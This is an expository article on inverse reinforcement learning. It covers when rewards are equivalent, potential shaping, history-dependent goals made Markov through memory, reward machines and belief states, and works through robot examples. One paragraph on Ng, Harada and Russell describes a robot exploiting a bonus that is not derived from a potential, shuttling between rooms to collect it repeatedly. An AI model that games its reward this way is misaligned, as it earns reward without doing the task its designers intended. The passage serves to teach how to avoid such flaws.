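# State augmentation and reward equivalence: how the choice of state decides which rewards behaviour can tell apart

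## Rewards, policies and what makes two rewards equivalent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A reward function represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to each thing that can happen at a step. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an observer watches how an agent behaves and tries to infer its reward function. There is usually no single answer, because many different rewards lead to exactly the same behaviour. Which rewards are equivalent in this way depends on what the observer counts as a state of the world. The observer has some freedom in this choice, because a goal that depends on the past becomes an ordinary reward function once the state includes a memory of the past. State augmentation means adding such a memory, or a belief about hidden facts, to the state.

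Engineers turn to IRL when they cannot write down the reward they want. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application, a model of travellers' route preferences for Google Maps. The model has 360 million parameters, was fitted to 110 million trips, and improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Economists have worked on the same problem for decades under the name dynamic discrete choice, usually to predict how people would respond to a new tax or price. In both fields, several rewards can explain the same choices.

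### Markov decision processes

The usual model of an agent and its surroundings is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function R, a distribution over starting states and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent takes an action a in state s, moves to a next state s′ with a probability that depends on s and a, and receives the reward R(s, a, s′).

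Suppose a robot moves between a mailroom and an office. The state is the room the robot is in, and the actions are "stay" and "go". Staying always works. The door between the rooms sticks, so going succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. The reward is 1 for every step that ends in the office and 0 for every other step, and γ is 0.9.

A policy π specifies the probability of each action in each state. An agent that follows a policy traces out a trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂ and so on, and the return of that trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards:

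G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 if it arrives one step later and 0.81 if two steps later. Discounting also keeps the infinite sum finite. The value V(s) of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and then follows the policy. Suppose the robot always goes when in the mailroom and always stays when in the office. The office has value 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The mailroom's value satisfies V = 0.8(1 + 0.9 × 10) + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, so it is about 9.76. This policy is optimal because no other policy does better from either room.

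"Markov" means that the next state may depend only on the current state and action, and the reward only on the current transition, however the agent got there. A reward that meets this restriction is a Markov reward. Suppose the robot's owner wants to give a reward of 1 for reaching the office only if the robot has already picked up a parcel. That is a sensible goal, but it is not a reward function in this MDP, because the state records the room and nothing about parcels.

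### Equivalence classes

An observer who watches the robot for long enough can work out its policy from how often it takes each action, at least in the rooms it keeps visiting. If we assume the observer knows the policy exactly, we can ignore sampling error and ask how much even perfect data can reveal about the reward.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives a general definition of when two rewards are equivalent. Let 𝓡 be the set of all reward functions on some given states and actions. The paper treats a data source as a function f that maps each reward function to the data it would produce, such as an optimal policy or a table of someone's preferences between trajectories. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ are equivalent exactly when f(R₁) = f(R₂). This divides 𝓡 into equivalence classes, and no amount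 of data from f can distinguish two members of the same class. If the members of each class differ only by changes of some kind X, the data identify the reward "up to X".

We can also use a function to describe what the observer wants the reward for. Let g take a reward and return what the observer needs, such as the best policy in this environment. If any two rewards that agree on f also agree on g, ambiguity in the data does no harm, because the observer can learn everything the task requires without finding the true reward.

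The definition starts from 𝓡, which requires a choice of states and actions. A reward function for the robot consists of eight numbers, one for each combination of two current rooms, two actions and two next rooms. If the robot also has one bit of memory, there are four states and 32 numbers, and the equivalence classes change as well. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) notes in a footnote that an observer generally has to know the states and actions already, because a policy is a function from states to actions. Most IRL theory assumes this knowledge.

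### Shaping, redistribution and scaling

Three ways of changing a reward recur throughout the theory. The most important is potential shaping. Choose any function Φ of the state, which researchers call the potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of every transition from s to s′. Along a trajectory the additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The sum telescopes because γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s₁) in the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left. As n grows, γⁿ shrinks to zero, so the total change in return is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's expected return therefore changes by the same amount, −E[Φ(s₀)], where the average is over starting states, and any policy that was better than another remains better by the same margin.

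In the robot's case, let Φ be 0 in the mailroom and 5 in the office. The reward for moving from the mailroom to the office rises from 1 to 5.5, the reward for staying in the office drops from 1 to 0.5, and the reward for returning to the mailroom drops from 0 to −5. Under the optimal policy, the value of the office is now 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, which is Φ(office) less than before, and the value of the mailroom is still 9.76. This holds even though the new reward looks like a different goal, with a large bonus for entering the office and a large penalty for leaving it.

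Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced potential shaping as a way to speed up learning by adding hints about progress without changing which policy is best. They found that some well-known "bugs" in earlier attempts came from bonuses that were not derived from a potential. For example, if the robot keeps the bonus of 4.5 for entering the office but no longer pays the matching charge for leaving, shuttling back and forth has an expected return of about 21.6 from the office, against 10 for staying put. The robot then does better by collecting the bonus repeatedly than by staying in the office. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that when the designer knows nothing about the MDP, potential shaping and positive linear transformations are the only changes guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

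An observer who knows the transition probabilities has more possible rewards to consider. Skalse and colleagues define S′-redistribution as any change to the rewards of the possible next states that keeps their mean the same for each state and action. When the robot tries to leave the mailroom, the door opens with probability 0.8. The robot receives 1 if the door opens and 0 if it sticks, so the mean reward is 0.8. A reward of 0 for an open door and 4 for a stuck one has the same mean, 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. Expected return depends on the reward only through these means, so both rewards give every policy the same value.

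Unlike shaping, redistribution preserves equivalence only for particular transition probabilities. If the door jams permanently, the altered reward yields 4 each time the robot pushes it, while the original yields 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transition probabilities of a new environment differ from the old ones, a redistribution of the true reward can be chosen to have any mean reward in the new environment, even though it is indistinguishable from the true reward in the old one.

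Positive scaling leaves all comparisons between policies unchanged. Multiplying every reward by 3, for example, makes the office worth 30 and the mailroom about 29.3.

Two rewards are equivalent in one natural sense if they rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate show that, in a given MDP, this holds if and only if some combination of potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling turns one reward into the other.

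### What each kind of data leaves open

An optimal policy is the least informative of the common data sources. Shaping, redistributing or scaling the reward leaves it unchanged, and so do many other changes, because it shows which actions are best but not how bad the others are. In the robot's original MDP, an attempt to leave the office has a mean reward of 0.2, but any value below about 1.18, even −1000, would give the same optimal policy. By Skalse and colleagues' theorem, a new reward preserves the optimal actions exactly when there is a function Ψ of the state such that the expected value of the new reward plus γΨ(s′) equals Ψ(s) for every action that was optimal before and is less than Ψ(s) for every other action. Ψ is then the new value function.

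Even this theorem needs the strong assumption that the agent takes every optimal action some of the time. Without it, the observer cannot conclude that an action the agent never takes is worse than the ones it does take, so a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour.

Most current IRL methods assume that the agent is not perfectly consistent. A maximum-entropy policy maximises the expected discounted sum of reward plus λ times the entropy of the agent's choices, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which measures how random they are. It gives every action some probability and gives better actions more. Economists derive the same behaviour by assuming that the agent always picks the best option, but that random shocks that only the agent sees change which option is best from moment to moment. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two accounts give identical choice probabilities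 for one standard distribution of shocks, so an observer cannot tell them apart from behaviour alone.

How often a maximum-entropy policy takes an inferior action gives information about how inferior that action is. Skalse and colleagues prove that such a policy identifies the reward only up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. Potential shaping leaves the policy unchanged because it lowers Q(s, a) by Φ(s) for every action in state s, and the choice probabilities depend only on differences in Q between actions. Scaling the reward, however, changes the policy. Suppose an agent with λ = 1 makes a single choice between two actions whose rewards differ by 1, and the episode then ends. The agent takes the better action 73 percent of the time, or 95 percent if the rewards are tripled. An observer can infer the reward's scale from these frequencies only by knowing λ, since tripling λ along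 with the rewards brings the figure back to 73 percent.

Another kind of evidence comes from comparisons, in which a person sees two trajectory fragments and says which is better, making more mistakes when the two are close. In the standard model, the person chooses ζ₂ over ζ₁ with probability exp(βG(ζ₂)) / [exp(βG(ζ₁)) + exp(βG(ζ₂))], where G is the return and β sets how reliable the judgements are. If the person may compare fragments of any length, the data determine the reward of every transition that can occur. This follows from comparing a one-step fragment with an empty one, whose return is zero. If the person prefers the single step with probability p, its reward must be (1/β) log(p/(1 − p)).

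Few real labelling schemes ask people to compare a piece of behaviour with an empty trajectory. Comparisons of whole trajectories, each beginning at a starting state, leave more of the reward undetermined, because potential shaping doesn't affect them if Φ takes the same value in all starting states. If the robot always starts in the mailroom, every potential meets this condition. Redistribution does affect the comparisons, because the person sees whether the door opened.

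| Data source | Potential shaping | S′-redistribution | Positive scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policies | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Maximum-entropy policy, λ known | No effect | No effect | Changes the data |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories, β known | No effect if Φ is equal in all starting states | Changes the data, except on transitions that cannot occur | Changes the data |
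| Noisy comparisons of any fragments, β known | Changes the data | Changes the data, except on transitions that cannot occur | Changes the data |

Noise in a person's choices helps reveal the scale of the reward, because someone who never made mistakes would reveal only the order of the returns. The error rates indicate how large the differences between returns are, but Skalse and colleagues point out that this depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form. Skalse and Abate find a similar sensitivity when the reward is inferred from a policy, where even a mild error in the assumed γ or transition probabilities can produce a very large error in the inferred reward.

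### A formula for every reward that fits

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) explicitly describes the whole equivalence class for maximum-entropy policies when rewards R(s, a) depend only on the state and action. In a single fixed MDP, any reward R(s, a, s′) can be put in this form by replacing it with its mean over next states, which leaves every policy's value unchanged. The restriction also rules out S′-redistribution, because the reward no longer depends on the next state.

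Let V(s) be the best achievable value from state s, with the entropy bonuses included, and let Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]. In each state the agent picks its action probabilities to maximise

Σ π(a|s) [Q(s, a) − λ log π(a|s)],

where the sum runs over actions and the maximum is V(s) itself. Setting the derivatives to zero, subject to the probabilities adding up to 1, shows that the bracket must have the same value for every action. Since V(s) is the average of the bracket over actions, that common value is V(s). So Q(s, a) − λ log π(a|s) = V(s), and writing out Q and rearranging gives

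R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

The observer knows π, λ, γ and the transition probabilities, so V is the only unknown on the right-hand side, and the policy does not constrain it. Any function v of the state can replace V in the formula to define a reward. Then R(s, a) + γE[v(s′)] equals λ log π(a|s) + v(s). The best achievable value must satisfy V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ), which follows from the condition above because the probabilities add up to 1. Putting v into the right-hand side of this equation gives v(s) + λ log Σ π(a|s), which equals v(s). So v satisfies the equation, and since γ is below 1, it is the only solution. Therefore v is the value function for the reward it defines, and π is that reward's maximum-entropy policy.

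Suppose λ = 1 and the robot goes with probability 0.9 when in the mailroom and stays with probability 0.9 when in the office. Two choices of V give the following rewards.

| State and action | Observed probability | Reward if V is 0 in both rooms | Reward if V is 0 in the mailroom and 10 in the office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailroom, go | 0.9 | −0.11 | −7.31 |
| Mailroom, stay | 0.1 | −2.30 | −2.30 |
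| Office, stay | 0.9 | −0.11 | 0.89 |
| Office, go | 0.1 | −2.30 | 5.90 |

When V is 10 in the office, the largest reward, 5.90, is for trying to leave the office, which the robot rarely does. The smallest, −7.31, is for leaving the mailroom, which it nearly always does. The robot acts this way because it takes future reward into account. Being in the office is worth 10, so it accepts the loss of 7.31 to get there and usually gives up the 5.90 to stay.

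Setting V to zero gives R = λ log π, which *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) singles out as a particularly simple member of the class. This reward describes an agent that considers only the immediate reward of each action and ignores later consequences. Cao and colleagues observe that many IRL methods tacitly assume such an agent. The data are consistent with this assumption, but they fit any other choice of V equally well.

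Any two rewards in the class differ by W(s) − γE[W(s′)], where W is the difference between their value functions. This is potential shaping with Φ = −W, except that the mean of Φ(s′) replaces Φ(s′). In Skalse and colleagues' terms, it is potential shaping followed by a redistribution that averages out the next state, so the two descriptions give the same class. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends such results from finite state and action spaces to very general ones, including continuous spaces.

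V is therefore the only ambiguity when rewards depend on state and action, and an observer who learned V by some other means could compute the reward exactly. Economists often supply the missing information by assuming the reward of one "anchor" action in each state. Applying the formula to the anchor actions then gives one linear equation per state, and together these equations have a unique solution for V. Observing the same agent under a second discount factor, or under sufficiently different transition probabilities, can also determine V up to a constant.

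Cao and colleagues explain the result by counting. With n states and k actions, a reward function has nk numbers, but a policy has only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. This leaves n unknowns, one for each state. The robot therefore has two unknowns without memory and four with one bit of memory.

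## Adding memory so that a history-dependent goal becomes Markov

Some simple goals do not correspond to any reward on states and actions. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two states, s₀ and s₁, and two actions, a₁ and a₂. The agent should take a different action in each state, but it doesn't matter which action it takes in which state. The paper compares the task to the logical function "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

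An agent that always takes the same action in a given state has four possible policies. The policy π₁₂ takes a₁ in s₀ and a₂ in s₁, and the others are named the same way. For this task, π₁₂ and π₂₁ are acceptable, while π₁₁ and π₂₂ are not. A reward expresses the task if each acceptable policy has a higher value than each unacceptable one.

### Why no Markov reward works

Suppose the agent starts in s₀ and both actions lead to the other state. The agent then alternates between the two states whatever it does, and the value of πᵢⱼ is

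Vᵢⱼ = R(s₀, aᵢ) + γR(s₁, aⱼ) + γ²R(s₀, aᵢ) + … = [R(s₀, aᵢ) + γR(s₁, aⱼ)] / (1 − γ²).

The first term in the bracket depends only on the choice in s₀ and the second only on the choice in s₁. Adding the values of the two acceptable policies counts each action once in each state. So does adding the values of the two unacceptable ones, and therefore

V₁₂ + V₂₁ = V₁₁ + V₂₂.

If both acceptable policies were better than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right, which is impossible under any Markov reward.

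Abel and colleagues prove that changing the transition probabilities or the discount factor would not help. If π₁₂ and π₂₁ are both optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, so π₁₁ and π₂₂ are optimal too. This argument could fail only if some choice in s₀ kept the agent from ever reaching s₁. But then two policies that make this choice and differ only in s₁ have the same value, even though only one of them is acceptable.

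Tasks like this are fairly common. A robot on a grid might have to keep moving in one direction, which can be any of the four, and no Markov reward makes those four policies better than all the rest. Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and used linear programming to check whether any Markov reward expressed each set. In nearly all the environments, some sets had no such reward. The share of sets that a Markov reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another.

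### Remembering the last action

A reward that depends on the agent's previous action solves the problem. Let m be the previous action, or "none" at the start. The reward is 0 on the first step, and after that it is 1 whenever the new action differs from m and 0 otherwise. Since π₁₂ and π₂₁ switch actions at every step, they earn 1 on each step after the first, for a discounted return of γ/(1 − γ), or 9 when γ is 0.9. The other two policies repeat one action forever and earn 0.

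This reward is Markov on the pairs (s, m), though not on the states s₀ and s₁ alone. The earlier proof does not apply to the pairs because the reward for taking a₂ in s₁ now depends on what the agent did in s₀. The same memory works for the robot on the grid, which should get a reward of 1 whenever it repeats its last direction.

In a list of anticipated questions, Abel and colleagues call history-based rewards of this kind sensible, but ask, "Must the state space also change so as to retain the Markov property?" They keep the states fixed, partly because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with length that a reward on histories may be too hard to learn.

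In the exclusive-or task, computing the reward requires memory of the last action, but the agent needs no memory because π₁₂ depends only on the current state. In many other tasks, the agent's best action also depends on the past. Standard MDP algorithms assume that the current state determines both the reward and the best action, so the usual practice is to add the memory to the state.

### The product construction

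The construction is the same for any memory with a deterministic update.

1. Choose a set of memory values and a starting value m₀.
2. Choose an update rule μ, which gives the next memory m′ = μ(m, s, a, s′) after each transition.
3. Let action a lead from (s, m) to (s′, m′) with probability P(s′|s, a) if m′ = μ(m, s, a, s′), and with probability 0 otherwise.
4. Define the reward on the pairs, as R(s, m, a, s′).

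To find the product state space, start with the pair (s₀, m₀), add every pair that some action can lead to, and repeat until no new pairs appear.

Because the update rule is deterministic, each trajectory in the original environment has exactly one counterpart in the product, with the same probability and the same rewards. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2006) uses this correspondence to define when an expanded MDP is equivalent to a process with history-dependent rewards. A policy on the expanded states then translates into a history-dependent policy on the original states with the same value, so an optimal policy for the product solves the original problem.

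*Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1997) gives two conditions the memory must meet, sufficiency and dynamic closure. A memory is sufficient if, together with the current state, it determines the reward. It is dynamically closed if the old memory and the latest transition determine the new memory.

A memory can meet the first condition and fail the second. Suppose a robot earns a reward for bringing coffee within two steps of a request. A flag that is on whenever a request came in the last two steps is enough to determine the reward. But if the flag is on and no new request arrives, the last request may have come one step ago or two, so the robot cannot tell whether to turn the flag off. A count of the steps since the last request meets both conditions.

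### A robot that delivers mail

A robot works in a building where the mailroom, the hallway and the office lie in a row, in that order. Its actions, "left" and "right", always work, except that moving into a wall leaves it where it is. Entering the mailroom loads mail. Entering the office with mail delivers it and gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0. The robot starts in the office with no mail.

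This reward cannot be defined on the three rooms alone, because moving from the hallway to the office sometimes gives a reward of 1 and sometimes 0. Adding one bit of memory, which records whether the robot has mail, is enough. Three rooms and two memory values make six pairs, but only four can occur. The robot always has mail in the mailroom, because it picks up mail on entering, and never has mail in the office, because it delivers the mail on entering.

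| State | After "left" | After "right" | Best achievable value (γ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, no mail | Hallway, no mail | Office, no mail | 2.12 |
| Hallway, no mail | Mailroom, with mail | Office, no mail | 2.36 |
| Mailroom, with mail | Mailroom, with mail | Hallway, with mail | 2.62 |
| Hallway, with mail | Mailroom, with mail | Office, no mail (pays 1) | 2.91 |

Under the best policy, the robot goes left until it has mail, then right until it delivers the mail. A delivery takes four steps, so the value V of being in the hallway with mail satisfies V = 1 + γ⁴V, which gives V ≈ 2.91. Every other value is 0.9 times the value of the next state on the round.

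Unlike the agent in the exclusive-or task, this robot needs memory to act well. If its policy could depend only on the room, it would have to treat the hallway the same way with and without mail. If it always went right from the hallway, it would never reach the mailroom, and if it always went left, it would never bring the mail back, so either policy would earn nothing. The best it could do is go right with probability p and left otherwise. The value of being in the hallway without mail is then p(1 − p)γ²/(1 − γ²), which is largest when p is one half. At that p, the value from the office is about 0.96, less than half of what the robot earns with one bit of memory.

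### Reward machines

Researchers often write this kind of memory as a reward machine, a finite automaton that changes state in response to events and determines the reward. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define one by the following parts:

- a finite set of events 𝒫, such as "the robot is in the mailroom";
- a finite set of machine states U, with a starting state u₀, and a separate set F of terminal states, which may be empty;
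- a transition function δᵤ, which takes a machine state and the set of events that are true at that step, and returns the next machine state;
- a reward function δᵣ, which assigns to each machine state an ordinary reward function on transitions (s, a, s′).

A labelling function L connects the machine to the environment by listing the events that are true in each transition. If the machine is in state u when the agent moves from s to s′, the agent receives δᵣ(u)(s, a, s′) and the machine moves to δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)). In the product construction, the machine states are the memory values, and δᵤ and L together form the update rule. In a "simple" reward machine, δᵣ gives a number for each machine state and set of events, rather than a reward function for each machine state.

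The mail robot's machine has two states, "no mail" and "mail". The event "mailroom" moves it from the first to the second, and the event "office" moves it back and gives a reward of 1. Toro Icarte and colleagues give a similar example in which an agent must bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in a state that gives no reward and moves to a second state when the agent gets coffee. From there, reaching the office gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. Stepping on a decoration at any point ends the task with no reward.

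### What a finite machine can express

A reward machine with one state can express any Markov reward. With more states, it can also express rewards that depend on which of finitely many regular expressions the history matches, where a regular expression is a pattern that a finite automaton can recognise. For example, it can reward a robot for every third delivery by cycling through three states, but it cannot give a reward equal to the number of deliveries so far, because it would need a new state for every number.

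*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al.) compares 17 ways of stating an objective by the policy rankings each can produce. It considers only policies that depend on the original states, so the agent gains no memory even when the reward does. Reward machines can still produce every ranking that Markov rewards can, and more, though adding memory does not remove every limit.

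Discounted reward machines cannot produce all rankings, however, because a tiny change in a policy makes only a tiny change in its expected discounted reward. Suppose the goal is to reach the office eventually, no matter how late. A policy that moves towards the office with any probability above zero at each step, even 0.001, is certain to arrive in the end, so all such policies meet the goal perfectly. A policy with probability zero fails completely. No discounted reward machine can rank the successful policies equally and the failing one below them, because the expected reward would have to jump at zero. Linear temporal logic, a language for describing sequences of events, can express this ranking. Subramani and colleagues doubt that any of the most expressive formalisms on their list is practical to optimise in general.

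### From temporal logic to language models

Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove began this line of research with *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996). They noted that recording enough history in the state always makes history-dependent rewards Markov, but that designing such states by hand is often difficult. In their method, the designer writes the reward in temporal logic, with operators such as "previously" and "since", and an algorithm builds an equivalent MDP.

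The algorithm works because the truth of each formula depends only on the current state and on which formulas were true one step earlier. For example, "the robot has been in the mailroom at some point" is true now if the robot is in the mailroom now, or if the statement was already true at the previous step. One bit can track this, and the rule for updating it follows from the statement's meaning. This logic is somewhat weaker than a finite automaton. As Thiébaux and colleagues point out, it cannot identify the histories that have an even number of steps with some condition true throughout, though an automaton can do so by alternating between two states.

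Toro Icarte, Klassen, Valenzano and McIlraith introduced reward machines in 2018 so that designers could write the automaton directly and learning algorithms could use it. In their 2020 paper, Toro Icarte and colleagues describe a method that learns from each step in the environment as if it had happened in every machine state. The algorithm can do this because it knows the machine's rules, so it can work out what the reward and the next machine state would have been in each case. An agent that enters the office without coffee therefore also learns how to get to the office once it has coffee. They prove that the basic version of the method still converges to an optimal policy.

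Later work relaxes the assumptions behind these machines. In *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025), the machine outputs probability distributions over rewards. The paper's example is a miner who brings ore to a market where prices vary. Earlier methods for learning a machine from experience handle such noise badly, because either no machine fits the data or the learned machine grows to fit random variation. Corazza and colleagues prove that two machines lead to the same optimal policy if their expected rewards are equal after every sequence of events. This resembles S′-redistribution, which also changes individual rewards while keeping their means. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) goes beyond finite memory by adding a stack, a list of unlimited length where the machine can add and remove items only at the top.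 With a stack, the machine can check, for instance, that a robot took as many steps right as it had just taken left.

Someone still has to write the machine and the labelling function. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to write the machine from a plain-language description of the task, and an image model to detect the events. The image model makes mistakes, and a single false detection could put the machine in the wrong state, so the system keeps a probability for each machine state and gives these probabilities to the agent as its memory. It completed more tasks than earlier reward methods based on image models in all three domains tested, which included a robot arm and collecting objects in a 3D world.

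Agents can also learn their own memory, usually in the internal state of a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) tested such networks on a grid with an invisible path. Each step off the path sent the agent back to the start, so it had to remember which squares were safe. Agents with no memory succeeded in at most 6 percent of episodes on average, while the best combination of network and reward reached 82 percent.

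### Clocks, running totals and full histories

When a goal has a deadline, the state must keep track of time. If a robot earns a reward only for reaching the office within ten steps, the state must include the number of steps left. Thiébaux and colleagues mention a care robot that should make sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours. For that goal, the state must include the time since the last pill.

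For goals that involve risk or a budget, the memory can be a running total. Suppose an agent needs at least 2 points by the end of a game and has one move left. It can take 1 point for certain or gamble on a 0.4 chance of 2 points. It should take the certain point if it already has 1, but gamble if it has none, even though the gamble averages only 0.8 points. Once the state includes the points so far and the number of moves left, the goal becomes an ordinary reward of 1 for finishing with at least 2 points. For a spending limit, the memory is the money left.

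An exact running total of discounted reward can carry as much information as the full history. Subramani and colleagues consider objectives that apply a function to each trajectory's total discounted reward and then average the results. They prove that these can express any objective that scores each whole trajectory and ranks policies by their average score. The proof chooses the rewards and the discount factor so that no two trajectories have the same total. For example, if an environment has at most nine possible transitions, we can give each one a different whole-number reward from 0 to 8 and set γ to 0.1. The total is then a number such as 3.172…, whose digits list the transitions in order.

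The full history is enough memory for any history-dependent reward, and updating it only requires adding the latest action and state. But the history gets longer at every step, so the agent never returns to a state during a run. A method that learns about each state separately therefore cannot use what happened earlier in a run to improve later choices in that run. The number of states also grows exponentially. The mail robot has 1,024 possible histories after ten steps and more than a million after twenty. Adding one bit of memory to the robot's original state instead gives four states, however long it runs.

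### The cost of memory and the smallest memory that works

Even a finite memory can be large. Rewarding an agent if a condition was true at any point in the last k steps requires only a count of the steps since it was last true. But if the reward depends on whether the condition was true exactly k steps ago, the memory needs a separate bit for each of the last k steps, as Thiébaux and colleagues note. When k is 10, there are 1,024 possible memory values.

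Memory also gives the agent more policies to choose from. The mail robot has eight deterministic policies if it can see only the room, and 16 on its four product states. In the exclusive-or task, the product has five reachable states, because the starting state has no previous action, and the number of deterministic policies grows from four to 32. The agent can still follow any old policy by ignoring its memory, but some of the new behaviour was impossible before. For example, the agent can now choose its first action by tossing a coin and then alternate, which earns the full value of 9. No policy on s₀ and s₁ can do this, even a random one, because the agent would have to remember how the coin landed. The original task did not specify whether this behaviour was acceptable, but it is among the best under the reward on the product.

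These drawbacks are a reason to look for the smallest memory that works, one that separates only the histories the agent needs to tell apart. Two histories that end in the same environment state are interchangeable if every possible continuation earns the same rewards after one as after the other. The smallest product has one state for each group of interchangeable histories. Any smaller product would merge two histories after which some continuation earns different rewards, and would get one of those rewards wrong. The groups also meet the two conditions of Bacchus and colleagues, because interchangeable histories earn the same reward on the next step and remain interchangeable after the same action and next state.

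The mail robot's histories form four groups. Those that end in the hallway split into two, because going right gives a reward of 1 after some of them and 0 after others. All histories that end in the mailroom are interchangeable, as are all those that end in the office. One bit of memory therefore gives the smallest possible product. Also recording whether the number of deliveries is even or odd would give the robot eight states with no benefit.

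*Feature Reinforcement Learning* (2009) builds a general approach to learning on the same idea. It aims to automatically find a map from histories to states that gives the same state to histories "not worth being distinguished".

The size of the smallest memory depends partly on whether rewards can depend on transitions or only on states. Thiébaux and colleagues give the example of an agent that is rewarded the first time it moves from s₀ to s₁, but not for later visits to s₁. In their model, the reward depends only on the current state, so the product needs four states: s₀ before the first visit, s₁ during the first visit, and both s₀ and s₁ afterwards. If the reward can depend on the transition, three states are enough, because the reward can be given for the first move into s₁ and the first visit no longer needs its own state.

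Hyde and Santos (2024), in *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, measure the size of the machine instead of the product. Their minimal reward machine has the fewest machine states and, among machines of that size, the fewest transitions between different machine states. They infer it from recorded trajectories that include the rewards. Memory is needed when these trajectories contain what they call a reward conflict, in which the same state, action and next state earn different rewards on different occasions. The mail robot produces a conflict if it enters the office sometimes with mail and sometimes without. Their method first looks for a two-state machine that resolves all the conflicts, and adds another state each time no such machine exists. The problem is harder for an observer who sees only behaviour, because that observer has no recorded rewards to compare.

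All these definitions require the product to give the right reward whatever the agent does. An agent that follows the best policy may need less memory. Bacchus and colleagues give the example of a reward for delivering an item within five steps of an order. In bad weather, a delivery may be too risky to attempt. The best policy can then ignore the time since the order, even though that time still affects what a delivery would earn. Their 1997 method therefore adds more memory than the task needs and leaves the planning algorithm to drop whatever turns out not to affect the best policy.

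## Belief states: memory for what the agent cannot see

The mail robot's one bit of memory records something the robot has seen. Agents often lack facts about the present as well. A robot in an office building may not know which floor it is on, because the corridors look alike. Its earlier observations are evidence about where it is now, so they matter even if its reward depends only on its current location.

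### Updating a belief

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent cannot see the state and instead receives an observation after each action. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines a POMDP by adding to an MDP a set of possible observations and a function O(s′, a, o), which gives the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′. The reward R(s, a) still depends on the hidden state.

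The agent's belief b assigns a probability b(s) to each hidden state, given everything the agent has done and observed. After taking action a, the agent first works out how likely each next state s′ is, by adding up P(s′|s, a)b(s) over all states s. When observation o arrives, Bayes' rule tells the agent to multiply each of these probabilities by the chance of seeing o in that state, and then to rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

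b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) Σ P(s′|s, a)b(s) / Pr(o|b, a).

The denominator is the sum of the numerator over all s′, which is the overall probability of observing o.

In the tiger problem, a classic example, an agent faces two closed doors. A tiger is behind one and treasure behind the other, with equal probability. Before opening a door, the agent can listen for the tiger. Suppose the sound comes from the correct side 85 percent of the time. Listening does not move the tiger, so only the second part of the update matters. If the agent hears the tiger on the left, its belief that the tiger is on the left becomes

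0.85 × 0.5 / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85.

A second sound from the left raises the belief to 0.97, while a sound from the right returns it to 0.5.

When actions change the state, the agent's belief changes too. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a corridor of four squares, with the goal in the third. The other three squares look the same, and the agent starts in one of them with equal probability. Moving east works with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent west, and a wall at either end stops it. If the agent moves east and does not see the goal, its beliefs for the first, second and fourth squares become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After another move east without seeing the goal, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. Not seeing the goal is evidence for the fourth square, because an agent that started in either of the first two would probably have reached the goal by now.

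### Why the belief can replace the history

To plan, the agent needs to predict its rewards and its future beliefs. The belief gives the expected reward of each action and the probability Pr(o|b, a) of each observation. The old belief, the action and the observation then determine the new belief. Nothing else about the history enters these calculations, so two histories that lead to the same belief have the same expected future rewards under any plan. In the tiger problem, hearing left, right and then left has the same effect as hearing left once, because the belief depends only on how many more sounds have come from the left than from the right.

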